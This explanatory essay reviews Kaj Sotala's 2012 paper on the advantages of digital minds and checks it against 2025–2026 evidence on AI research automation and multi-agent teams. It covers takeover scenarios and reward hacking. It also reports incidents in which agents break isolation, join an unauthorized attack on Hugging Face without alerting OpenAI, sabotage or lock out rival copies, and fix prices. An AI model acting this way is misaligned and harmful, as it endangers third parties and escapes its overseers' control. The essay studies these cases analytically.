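# Kaj Sotala's "Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds" (2012)

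## What the paper argues and where it came from

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala catalogues reasons why a mind running on a computer might become better than humans at achieving its goals. Sotala was then at the University of Helsinki and a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He argues that such a mind might think faster than a person, rewrite its own software, copy itself, work with its copies without conflict, and avoid some human reasoning errors. How quickly it could use these advantages, he argues, depends largely on how fast computer hardware improves and how easy minds are to modify.

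### Terms

A digital mind is any mind that runs on a computer, and Sotala considers two kinds. An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a hypothetical human mind copied into software by closely replicating a brain. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can reach goals across a wide range of domains. Its designers build it without copying a brain, and it may have little in common with human psychology. Engineers could design an AGI to be easy to inspect and change. An upload might be harder to inspect and change, because people might learn to replicate brains before they understand them.

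Sotala cited a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which suggested that uploads might be feasible by mid-century. Human uploads are still hypothetical. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), neural recording comes close to covering a whole brain only in the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. A detailed map of a mouse brain would be gigantic, and a human brain is about 1,000 times larger. Sotala's claims about uploads therefore remain theoretical, and his catalogue of advantages can be tested in practice only against AI systems. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), he quoted two surveys of conference attendees, one of which had only 21 respondents according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for an AGI that could pass the third grade and 2050 for human-level machine intelligence.

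The paper takes its definition of intelligence from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines it as how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would also fit machines whose senses, bodies and surroundings are nothing like ours. IQ was unsuitable because it only ranks a person against a population, and the population of machines keeps changing. In a companion survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. Most described intelligence as a property of an agent interacting with an environment, tied it to success at some goal, and made it depend on how well the agent adapts when goals and environments change. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't mention learning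 or understanding because an agent would need both to succeed in a wide range of environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still places this definition among the closest to a consensus.

Sotala then broadens the idea to optimization power, a term he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. It means an agent's overall ability to achieve its goals, which depends on its allies and resources as well as its mental faculties. A mediocre general with an army has more optimization power than a brilliant one in prison. An AI could therefore gain optimization power without getting smarter, for instance by earning money.

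Sotala defines an advantage as any factor that may lead digital minds to accumulate more optimization power than humans. He also defines disadvantages, as factors that work the other way, but he gives them no category of their own and mentions them only in passing, so his catalogue can't show whether the advantages outweigh them. For example, a mind that edits its own motives may damage its ability to pursue its original goals, and mass copying could push the wages of uploads down to the cost of running them.

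In a hard takeoff, an AGI gains advantages and influence so quickly that it becomes a dominant power before humans can properly react. Yudkowsky, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and others had discussed this scenario for years before 2012. Sotala mentions human extinction as a possible result if people are badly prepared.

### The core argument

The worry is that if digital minds, as a group, come to have more optimization power than humanity and very different goals from ours, their goals will prevail where the two conflict. Most humans would probably judge the result very bad. This could happen without a single machine ruling the world, because many digital minds could hold that much power together even if none of them were dominant.

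Sotala discusses goals only briefly. He writes that human preferences are complex and poorly understood, so there is a strong possibility that only a narrow subset of all possible goals would lead to outcomes that humans would favor. He cites Yudkowsky and a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm. This argument is weaker than it may look, because we cannot infer from a claim about all possible goals which ones developers will actually give their systems, or how often they will miss that narrow subset when they aim for it.

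The catalogue covers power, the other half of the argument, and also leaves a gap. The core argument compares digital minds with humanity, which has governments, companies, armies and several billion brains, but most entries in the catalogue compare a digital mind with one biological person. It is much easier to show that a machine thinks faster than a person than to show that machines could be more powerful than human civilization.

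### The catalogue

The table gives Sotala's four categories. The last column shows whether each advantage depends on more hardware, on minds being easy to modify, or on both.

| Category | Advantage | In a few words | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Serial power | Thinking faster | Hardware |
| Hardware | Parallel power and memory | Considering more at once | Both |
| Self-improvement | Better algorithms | Same work with less computing | Modifiability |
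| Self-improvement | New mental modules | Purpose-built faculties, such as a sense for code | Both |
| Self-improvement | Modifiable motivation | No boredom, fatigue or procrastination | Modifiability |
| Co-operation | Copyability | New workers as fast as hardware allows | Hardware |
| Co-operation | Perfect co-operation | Copies with one shared set of goals | Modifiability |
| Co-operation | Superior communication | Higher bandwidth, fewer misunderstandings | Both |
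| Co-operation | Transfer of skills | One mind learns, the others install | Modifiability |
| Human handicaps | Limited computation, faulty heuristics | Shortcuts that misfire in modern settings | Both |
| Human handicaps | Human-centric bias | People model other minds as if human | Both |
| Human handicaps | Socially motivated thinking | Beliefs that win allies over beliefs that are true | Both |

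In his discussion section, Sotala lists the advantages that rest on each condition, but neither list includes better algorithms or modifiable motivation. The table puts both under modifiability because he concludes that, apart from hardware and copying, nearly all the advantages rely on it. The three human handicaps get the same entry because he treats "overcoming biases" as a single item.

The paper's abstract lists four categories of advantages, as does *AI advantages*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research. Some summaries list only three. John Danaher's 2013 summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists hardware, self-improvement and co-operation, and sets aside the avoidance of human biases in one sentence.

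### The two conditions

"The faster hardware advances, the steeper the takeoff," Sotala writes. Faster hardware lets digital minds think faster, and more hardware also helps them copy themselves, communicate, design new mental modules and correct their biases. The amount of computing power that already exists when digital minds arrive matters too. If software develops more slowly than hardware, the first digital minds could have far more computing power available than they need to run, which Sotala calls a hardware overhang. On this view, slow progress in AI software isn't reassuring, because the surplus grows with every year of delay.

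Even if hardware stopped improving, digital minds might stay roughly level with humanity for a while and then pull ahead after one breakthrough. To show how much hardware could still improve, Sotala cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram computer of ordinary matter to perform 10^40 operations per second. That is a physical limit, though, and is very little guide to what chipmakers could build.

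The paper is more tentative about modifiability. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, had argued that there may be no mathematical way to connect the behavior of a mind's parts to the behavior of the whole. If he is right, a digital mind could not work out improvements to itself from theory. It would have to search through related designs to see what worked, which is slower but still possible. Sotala also raises a related question from Anna Salamon and colleagues, which is whether the core of general intelligence is a compact theory, like relativity, or a collection of separate tricks. If it is a collection of tricks, improving minds might be slow and difficult. Sotala does not choose between the two possibilities.

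The table shows which advantages depend on the answer to that question. A digital mind that nobody understood could still run on faster machines, and it could still be copied, because copying a file doesn't require understanding its contents. It would lose much of the self-improvement category and a good part of the co-operative one, but it would still have substantial advantages.

Sotala also responds to an objection to the whole enterprise from a 2010 conference paper by Bach. Bach argues that corporations, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AGI would strengthen them without creating a fundamentally new situation. Sotala replies that organizations can add people, which gives them something like parallel processing power, but they cannot make anyone think faster or design new mental modules. They use practices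 such as peer review to fight bias, but then acquire new biases such as groupthink. As they grow, they lose efficiency, and small interest groups inside them can hijack their goals. The reply identifies things that organizations cannot do, but it is less convincing as an answer to Bach, who could say that organizations would own the AGIs, so the comparison should be between organizations with AGI and AGIs acting alone.

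### From the 2010 paper to the 2012 article

Sotala had made a bolder version of the case in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (2010), a paper of only a few pages for a European conference on computing and philosophy in Munich. It already had four categories, but they were slightly different. The third, "other advantages from software", was mainly about copying. Most of the material on human biases was under self-improvement, and the category of human handicaps covered only people's difficulty in imagining minds unlike their own.

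The paper's most striking passage is about speed. Sotala began with the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that the brain performs about 10^11 operations per second. A full biological emulation would need between 10^18 and 10^25, and that much computing power might cost $1 million sometime between 2019 and 2044. If researchers worked out the brain's principles by studying such emulations, then wrote leaner algorithms that did the same job, he wrote, we "might suddenly have AI systems" that could think 25 years' worth of thoughts in about eight seconds.

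Twenty-five years is roughly 790 million seconds, so the claim implies a speedup of about 100 million, the ratio between a machine of 10^19 operations per second and Moravec's figure for the brain. The result depends heavily on that figure. With Bostrom's estimate of 10^14, which Sotala cites in the later paper, the same calculation gives a little over two hours. The calculation also assumes that all the extra computing power turns into speed, even though, according to the 2010 paper, new computers were gaining mostly in parallel power, which speeds up only some tasks.

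The 2010 conclusion was equally strong: an AI "can become close to impossible for humanity to effectively control." Even an AI that was not hostile might need resources that humans were using.

In 2011 Sotala posted a draft of a longer version on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI, under the title *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*. By then the four categories had their final names. The reception was lukewarm. One commenter found the draft "kind of lacking in meat", and another asked whether Sotala was keeping it conservative on purpose and complained that they had learned nothing new.

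Several of the readers' suggestions match what he later published. They told him to cite the philosopher David Chalmers on the singularity, and he did. They proposed a new sense for perceiving computer code, which he had cut from an earlier version, and the published paper includes it. One commenter suggested that an upload could cure its own lack of motivation by wireheading, which means altering itself to feel successful or rewarded. The published paper describes wireheading as a danger, because a mind that has deluded itself in this way may no longer want to repair the damage. The paper leaves out another suggestion, chips custom-built for particular algorithms.

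The finished article came out in June 2012 in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, in a *Special Issue on Mind Uploading* edited by Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, and Matthew Ikle'. The issue's topic may help explain why the article gives uploads so much space alongside AI. Most of the other articles in the issue deal with brain scanning, personal identity and whether uploading could work.

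The 2012 paper drops the eight-second claim and the conclusion that AI could become nearly impossible to control. Sotala instead writes that the extent to which digital minds could realize the advantages "is an open question." He also suggests that hard takeoff may have received a disproportionate share of attention. He grants that people concerned with safety have good reason to plan for it, because if a digital mind could reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, nobody would have time to respond afterward.

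Sotala complains that arguing over whether a hard takeoff is plausible draws attention away from slower dangers. Digital minds could remain fairly weak for a long time, until an advance in hardware or software suddenly made them much more powerful. Or several coalitions could keep one another in check for years until something upset the balance. The 2012 paper is more cautious than its predecessor about how much anyone can know, but hardly more reassuring, since a reader who rejects an overnight takeoff still has these slower routes to worry about.

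## Faster hardware and self-improvement

A single mind can have the first five advantages in the catalogue, even if it has no copies or allies. Two come from hardware and three from the mind's ability to change itself.

### Serial speed

Sotala writes that a mind with twice the serial power of a human brain might experience two seconds for each second we do, and think twice as many thoughts in each of our seconds. Even a mind that runs only 10% faster gains about 36 days of thinking a year, which he expects would let it outcompete any slower mind with equal skills and resources.

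Language models already write faster than people. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) estimates that one running copy of a model produces about ten words a second, or 600 a minute. Adults type perhaps 40 words a minute and read roughly 240, so a model at that speed writes more than twice as fast as a person can read. But writing speed is a poor measure of thinking speed. Forethought warns that the first AI systems able to do all of an AI researcher's work might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's.

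Sotala also describes a "speed explosion", in which fast minds design faster computers and then run on them. Suppose designers need two years of their own time to double computer speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The total never exceeds four years, no matter how many doublings follow.

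Hardware doublings can keep getting faster only if thinking is all that new hardware requires. The chips also have to be manufactured, and Sotala names the time needed to build computers as a possible bottleneck. If every generation needed six months of manufacturing that no amount of thought could shorten, doublings could never come faster than one every six months. That would be extremely fast by today's standards, but it would be steady exponential growth rather than an explosion.

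### Parallel power

Parallel power speeds up a task only if the work can be split. The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out the limit in 1967. If a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, then n processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

When 95% of the work can run in parallel (f = 0.95), using 1,000 processors (n = 1,000) makes it only about 20 times faster. The other 5% has to run in sequence and takes as long as before, so even an unlimited number of processors could not raise the speedup above 20 times.

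John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with bigger computers take on bigger problems, and that the added work is mostly parallel. If 1,000 processors spend 95% of a run working in parallel, they do about 950 times as much work as one processor could in the same time. Both Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas can be right, because Amdahl's assumes a fixed problem size and Gustafson's assumes a fixed running time.

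Sotala concludes that extra parallel power might give a mind something like a larger working memory, letting it follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more factors in a decision. He also notes that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species, which suggests that more parallel power could make a mind smarter in general. Language models are better evidence for this than rats. Forethought describes GPT-3 as little more than a scaled-up GPT-2, yet GPT-3 could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly babbled.

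Amdahl's reasoning applies to organizations as well as processors. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, used a similar argument in 2026 to estimate how much AI speeds up an AI lab. If researchers spend half their time on things other than coding, and that work can't go faster, then even instant coding can only double their output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

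### Computing needs and the hardware overhang

In 2012 nobody knew how much computing power a mind would need, and the estimates Sotala collected vary widely. For an AGI they run from 10^11 to 10^14 FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), though one author thought an ordinary computer of the day might be enough. An upload would probably need more, between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOPS, because an emulation has to copy the brain's biology in detail, while an AGI's designers can use any algorithm that works.

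In 2026, $1 million, the price in the upload forecast, buys roughly 5.6 × 10^16 FLOPS at 16-bit precision, excluding the cost of servers and electricity. This assumes 25 Nvidia B200 data-center chips at $40,000 each, with a peak of about 2.2 × 10^15 FLOPS per chip. At 4-bit precision the total is about four times higher. The 16-bit total is several hundred times the top AGI estimate, but even the 4-bit total falls short of the lowest estimate for an upload, which was forecast to be affordable by 2019.

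Computing power is not the main thing holding back brain emulation. Researchers still have no detailed map of a human brain to run.

One B200 has about 20 times the computing power of the top AGI estimate. If those estimates were right, the world has had a hardware overhang for years, and the first capable AI should have had far more computing power available than it needed. Instead, the most capable systems came from training runs that occupied large data centers for months. Developers built those data centers because their methods needed them, so there was no idle surplus.

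A surplus of computing power can still appear in two ways. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so once training ends, the same machines can run a very large number of copies. A surplus could also come from a big improvement in how AI systems learn. Forethought expects that the first AI able to automate AI research will have used orders of magnitude more computing in training than a human brain uses in growing up. If someone found a way to close much of that gap, existing data centers would suddenly be much larger than necessary. This is close to the overhang Sotala described, except that the surplus would come from a discovery about learning rather than a long delay in inventing AI.

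### Better algorithms

A digital mind could improve the algorithms it runs on. In Sotala's simplest example, an AGI reads a paper describing a better version of an algorithm it already uses and switches to it. The process becomes recursive if the change helps the AGI find further improvements. For example, an AGI with better pattern recognition might notice inefficiencies in itself, and fixing them would free up processing time to look for more.

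Sotala cites a report by US presidential science advisers to show how much algorithms can matter. Performance on a production-planning benchmark improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000. Better algorithms accounted for the other factor of roughly 43,000, or about one doubling a year for 15 years.

AI software seems to improve faster than that. Forethought estimates that its efficiency doubles about every six months. This estimate is a compromise between eight months for training language models, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months, and about four months for the cost of running them. Forethought also cites a survey of algorithms of all kinds, which found that nearly half of the classes had barely improved on large problems over several decades. Production planning was an unusually favorable case, and a mind that searched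 its own code for efficiency gains would probably find some parts that hardly improve.

AI has already sped up its own training slightly. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had found a better way to divide up the matrix multiplications used in training Gemini. The affected code ran 23% faster, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. This implies that the code took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so Amdahl's law again limited the overall gain.

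### New mental modules

Sotala argues that specialized mental faculties outperform general ones, because a general problem has unlimited possible solutions and a system without built-in direction struggles to search through them. He mentions proposed human modules for recognizing faces, detecting cheaters and handling numbers. A mind that could design its own modules might outperform biological minds in any domain, even with no hardware advantage. The most valuable module would be one for making other modules.

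One of Sotala's examples is Yudkowsky's "codic cortex", a sense for computer code. People see a blue object as blue even under yellow or red light. A mind with a codic cortex would similarly recognize two programs for the Fibonacci sequence, one recursive and one iterative, as the same piece of code. Human programmers have no such sense, and any diagram of a large program shows only a small part of it.

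AI became very good at code without anyone designing a codic cortex. GPT-3 learned to program from general training on text, and later models improved with more computing and further training, some of it on programming tasks. This counts against the idea that a mind needs purpose-built faculties to excel in a new domain, but it doesn't show that modules are useless. Sotala follows psychologists who define a module by the kind of information it processes, regardless of where it is in the brain or how it developed. A trained network could contain specialized circuits for code that fit this definition, but they would be a product of training, and the model couldn't necessarily design another set for a different subject.

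### Motivation

A mind that never got bored, tired or burned out would have a clear advantage over people. An AGI might be built without boredom. Sotala takes two methods for uploads from the researcher Carl Shulman. Operators could save a copy of an upload while it was rested and later replace the tired upload with that copy, or edit the effects of fatigue out of its brain state.

Today's models don't get bored, but they can still drift off course during long tasks. According to Forethought, AI systems in early 2025 could beat human experts on some AI research tasks when both had two hours, but the humans did better as the time grew. The gap has since narrowed but not closed. The newsletter The Rundown AI reported that in OpenAI's September 2026 data, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in.

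A mind that can change its own motives also risks wireheading. Sotala's example is an upload that fears its friends dying and gives itself the delusion that they are always alive. To protect its original goals, a mind could try to prove formally that a change would preserve them, or first test the change intensively on copies of itself.

Wireheading differs from reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way the task does not permit, though people sometimes confuse the two. For *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI models plan AI experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had an AI auditor check every run for reward hacking. It flagged none of the official submissions from the current leading models. Among invalid submissions, the most common violation was training on data reserved for checking the results. A model that does this has cheated, but its motives are unchanged and, unlike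 a wireheaded mind, it has not deceived itself about what it did.

### Can anyone work out what to change?

Loosemore objects that the behavior of a mind may not follow mathematically from the behavior of its parts. If he is right, or if intelligence has no compact theory, all three self-improvement advantages would be in doubt. Sotala replies that a digital mind could still experiment systematically by making thousands or even millions of altered copies of itself, testing them over a long period and deleting the ones that were no better.

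Modern AI research is much closer to this fallback than to a compact theory. Researchers try changes to a model's architecture, data and training, and keep what works, often without being able to explain why. But performance rises predictably with the computing power used in training. Forethought notes that OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Loosemore may be right that a system's overall behavior can't be derived from its parts, but engineers can still predict some features of a large system from small trials, which reduces the computing the search needs.

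Trial and error still takes a lot of computing power. Every altered copy needs hardware to run on, and many changes to a modern AI system require a new training run before anyone can judge them. If minds improve mainly through experiments, a shortage of computing power slows self-improvement too, so the hardware and modifiability conditions are not really separate.

### AI in AI research

Sotala imagined a mind that edits its own source code. In 2026, the improvement happens inside a company, where a model writes code and runs experiments, staff decide what to use, and months of training produce a different and better model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and states that "We are not there yet." Sotala's looser definition requires only that improvements lead to further improvements,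 so the people and models inside an AI company may already meet it together.

The labs have started to publish measurements. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much of the company's AI research its Claude models perform. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. In August Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. A lenient grader would probably inflate both the February and August figures, so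 the exact level is less certain than the steep rise.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reported that the agents failed 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models. Each researcher was also running more experiments, but The Rundown AI pointed out that OpenAI had more computing power by then, which makes it hard to tell how much of the increase in experiments came from the agents.

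In an outside check of one lab, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. Readers can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

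Faster progress can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, well before agents did much research. This acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested a narrower skill, choosing experiments. In TasteVal, a model or a human expert proposes experiments on one of eight research problems, and a fixed coding agent carries them out on a single chip, using up to 40 hours of chip time. The best human attempt used 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed to reach the same score (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). This ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores show no such acceleration and have doubled every 14.6 months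 since 2023. In each task, the problem was already chosen and feedback was quick, which is often not the case in real research.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Forethought asks what would happen if AI did all AI research while hardware stayed fixed. Its toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months, and in the model infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

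The general version depends on r, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

For image recognition, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. But the field's computing power was growing throughout the period, so some of the progress may have come from larger experiments. After allowing for fixed hardware, Forethought's best guess for r is about 0.5 to 2. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes about 30% less time. Forethought considers a self-sustaining acceleration "at least decently likely", but its range also includes values of r at which progress would slow down.

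Another obstacle is that a new model can take months to train. Forethought replies that efficiency gains can shorten the wait. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut a run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. An explosion would require developers to keep shortening runs this way with each new generation, but so far they have mostly used efficiency gains to train more capable models.

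## Copying, co-operation and human bias

Sotala's remaining advantages concern what digital minds could do as a group, and the mistakes that people make and digital minds might avoid.

### Copying

A new human worker takes nine months of gestation and then close to two or even three decades of growing up and training. Sotala cites an estimate that raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. Anyone with enough hardware could copy a digital mind very quickly, and the copy could start work with all the original's skills.

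The economist Robin Hanson worked out how copying would affect wages. If a copy earns $20 an hour and its hardware costs $1 an hour, making more copies is profitable, but each new one competes for the same jobs and lowers the wage. Copying stops being profitable only when the wage has fallen to about $1. Hanson imagined many billions of digital minds living in the volume of a skyscraper, at rents most humans couldn't afford. Each would be poor, but together they would control a great deal of wealth if they could agree on how to use it. Sotala points out that uploads might co-operate no better than people do, in which case copying could leave them worse off.

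Today's AI models don't earn wages. Hanson's reasoning may apply to the price of their work, but the companies that run the models keep the income, so the copies don't end up owning anything.

AI agents are already routinely copied in large numbers. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of tests, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Running copies still costs money. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent about $400,000 of usage credits in six days on AI agents that read the records of those tests.

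### The estimate of 12,000 copies

Sotala also estimated how many copies a single mind could run on a network of hijacked home computers. The largest such network in the studies he cites had 350,000 machines. He mentions Folding@home, a volunteer computing project whose 290,000 clients reached about 10^15 FLOPS together, or roughly 3.4 × 10^9 each. He then assumes that home computers become 100 times more powerful and that a mind needs 10^13 FLOPS. He doesn't show his working, but these figures reproduce his answer:

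350,000 × 100 × (10^15 / 290,000) / 10^13 ≈ 12,000

The result depends almost entirely on the last assumption.

| FLOPS needed per mind | Where the figure comes from | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | Moravec's estimate | 1.2 million |
| 10^13 | Sotala's assumption | 12,000 |
| 10^14 | Bostrom's estimate | 1,200 |
| 10^18 | Lowest estimate for an upload | None |

Sotala calls his estimate relatively conservative, but 350,000 machines is the top of the range he cites. Another study found that the effective size of these networks rarely exceeded a few thousand machines. Each copy would need the combined power of about 29 home computers, so 3,000 machines would run only about 100 copies. The computers running each copy would also have to exchange data over the internet while the mind was thinking.

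The imaginary network has a total capacity of about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOPS. About 55 of the Nvidia B200 chips priced in the previous section have the same peak performance, and a large AI data center has many thousands of chips. The number of copies therefore depends far more on who controls the data centers than on home computers.

### Why copies might co-operate

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups of rational, selfish people often fail to get things that all of them want. His argument concerns public goods, which benefit everyone in the group, including members who didn't contribute. Suppose a contribution costs c and produces a total benefit b, spread evenly over n members. The group gains if b is greater than c, but the contributor gains only if b/n is greater than c. In a group of 1,000, someone who spends $10 to create $1,000 of benefits gets $1 back. Each member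 does better by waiting for the others to pay, which is called free riding.

Copies with one shared goal would not have this problem. Each would count the full benefit b, whichever copy received it, and would contribute whenever b exceeded c. They would need no contracts or policing. They might also care less about their own survival. An agent normally has to survive to pursue its goals, but its survival matters much less to those goals if thousands of copies will carry on the work.

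Carl Shulman called a group of uploads like this a "superorganism". Its members would accept deletion as long as other copies survived, and they might use psychological techniques to strengthen their bond. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, considered connecting minds directly so that each could verify the other's commitment to their common goal.

Copying a mind doesn't automatically produce this harmony. Two copies of a selfish person would each want the money for themselves. To avoid this conflict, the copies need a goal such as "the theorem gets proved" rather than "I get paid". Even then, they have to work out who is doing what.

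### Teams of agents

The best evidence for large teams comes from mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days with direction from a researcher. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the agents produced 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones, so any agent could find an unproved statement that was ready to work on.

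In November a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher steering the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues, 2026) describes one lead agent and 999 helpers that shared a database and finished in 28.7 hours. They had a head start from a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem and from 47 lemmas that the September team had already proved. They took about a ninth of the September team's time and wrote a third as much text, so more than ten times as many agents produced only about three times as much text per hour. Some of the helpers were probably waiting for tasks or for the computer to check their work.

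A formal proof suits a team of copies unusually well, because it splits into separate pieces and a computer rejects any piece that is wrong. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a messier task, in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Every game was bad. Agents running older models wrote conflicting code, much of which never made it into the game. Most newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only one, Sonnet 5, shared code extensively and still got most of it accepted. Appointing one agent as CEO made little difference.

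Coordination also sometimes adds less than it first appears to. In another test, 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 software flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the team used about four times as much text and searched more widely. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the areas assigned to the separate agents, the two groups found similar numbers for the same amount of text.

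Agents running the same model also fell into the kind of trap Olson described. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does, they all betrayed one another at the same time. When agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity, they flooded it. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Yet agents did co-operate when it served their goal. When agents acting as rival sellers, each told to maximize its own profit, had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

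Conflicting instructions can turn copies against each other. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same software to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. Copies of every model tested began sabotaging their rivals. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though some only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

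Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the problem in *Worse Together*. They simulated people sharing things such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A team leader and clearly stated priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. So copies need compatible instructions as well as identical software to co-operate as perfectly as Sotala describes, and today their instructions usually come from different users.

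### The July 2026 incident

The largest known case of copies acting together was unplanned. Some of the agents in OpenAI's July tests found a way to exchange messages, although they were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 took part, and about 700 of those later joined an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model.

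Wijk and colleagues saw hardly any free riding, in which agents use what others have posted and contribute little. Olson's theory would predict it, because each agent had its own task to pass or fail. But agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail so that others could learn from the result.

The agents were not a superorganism, though. Coordinating agents mostly recruited volunteers with little time left, some of whom concluded that they had probably already failed. Some agents needed persuading. One dropped a risky experiment after judging that the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit to the group. Agents also got in each other's way, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a plan before going ahead.

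Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined the attack. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, and another took part but held back from shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines.

According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Among 1,200 people, somebody would probably have told OpenAI. That makes groups of copies harder to police than groups of people, where conspirators have to worry about informers.

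It isn't clear from the incident why the agents were willing to help. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain part of it. The investigators had to rely on AI to read most of the records and found it error-prone, so the scale of the co-operation is better established than any one agent's motives.

### Communication

People often misunderstand one another because they attach different concepts to the same words. Sotala suggests that copies would misunderstand one another less often because their concepts would be nearly identical. A digital mind might also have a module that simulated how different listeners would interpret a message and added the caveats each listener needed. Digital minds could exchange far more information at once than people can by speaking or reading, and might even share thoughts directly.

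As an example of what direct sharing could add, Sotala and Valpola describe an economist who needs something a physicist knows. Neither can tell which piece of physics is relevant, so neither thinks to bring it up. If their minds were joined, they could notice the connection without a long explanation.

Anthropic tested much the same problem with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, and the facts that favored the right one were scattered among the agents. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running other models did so in 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance. All four agents in a group ran the same model, so they presumably had very similar concepts. Groups failed because the decisive facts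 never came up, or because no agent pressed them after a consensus formed.

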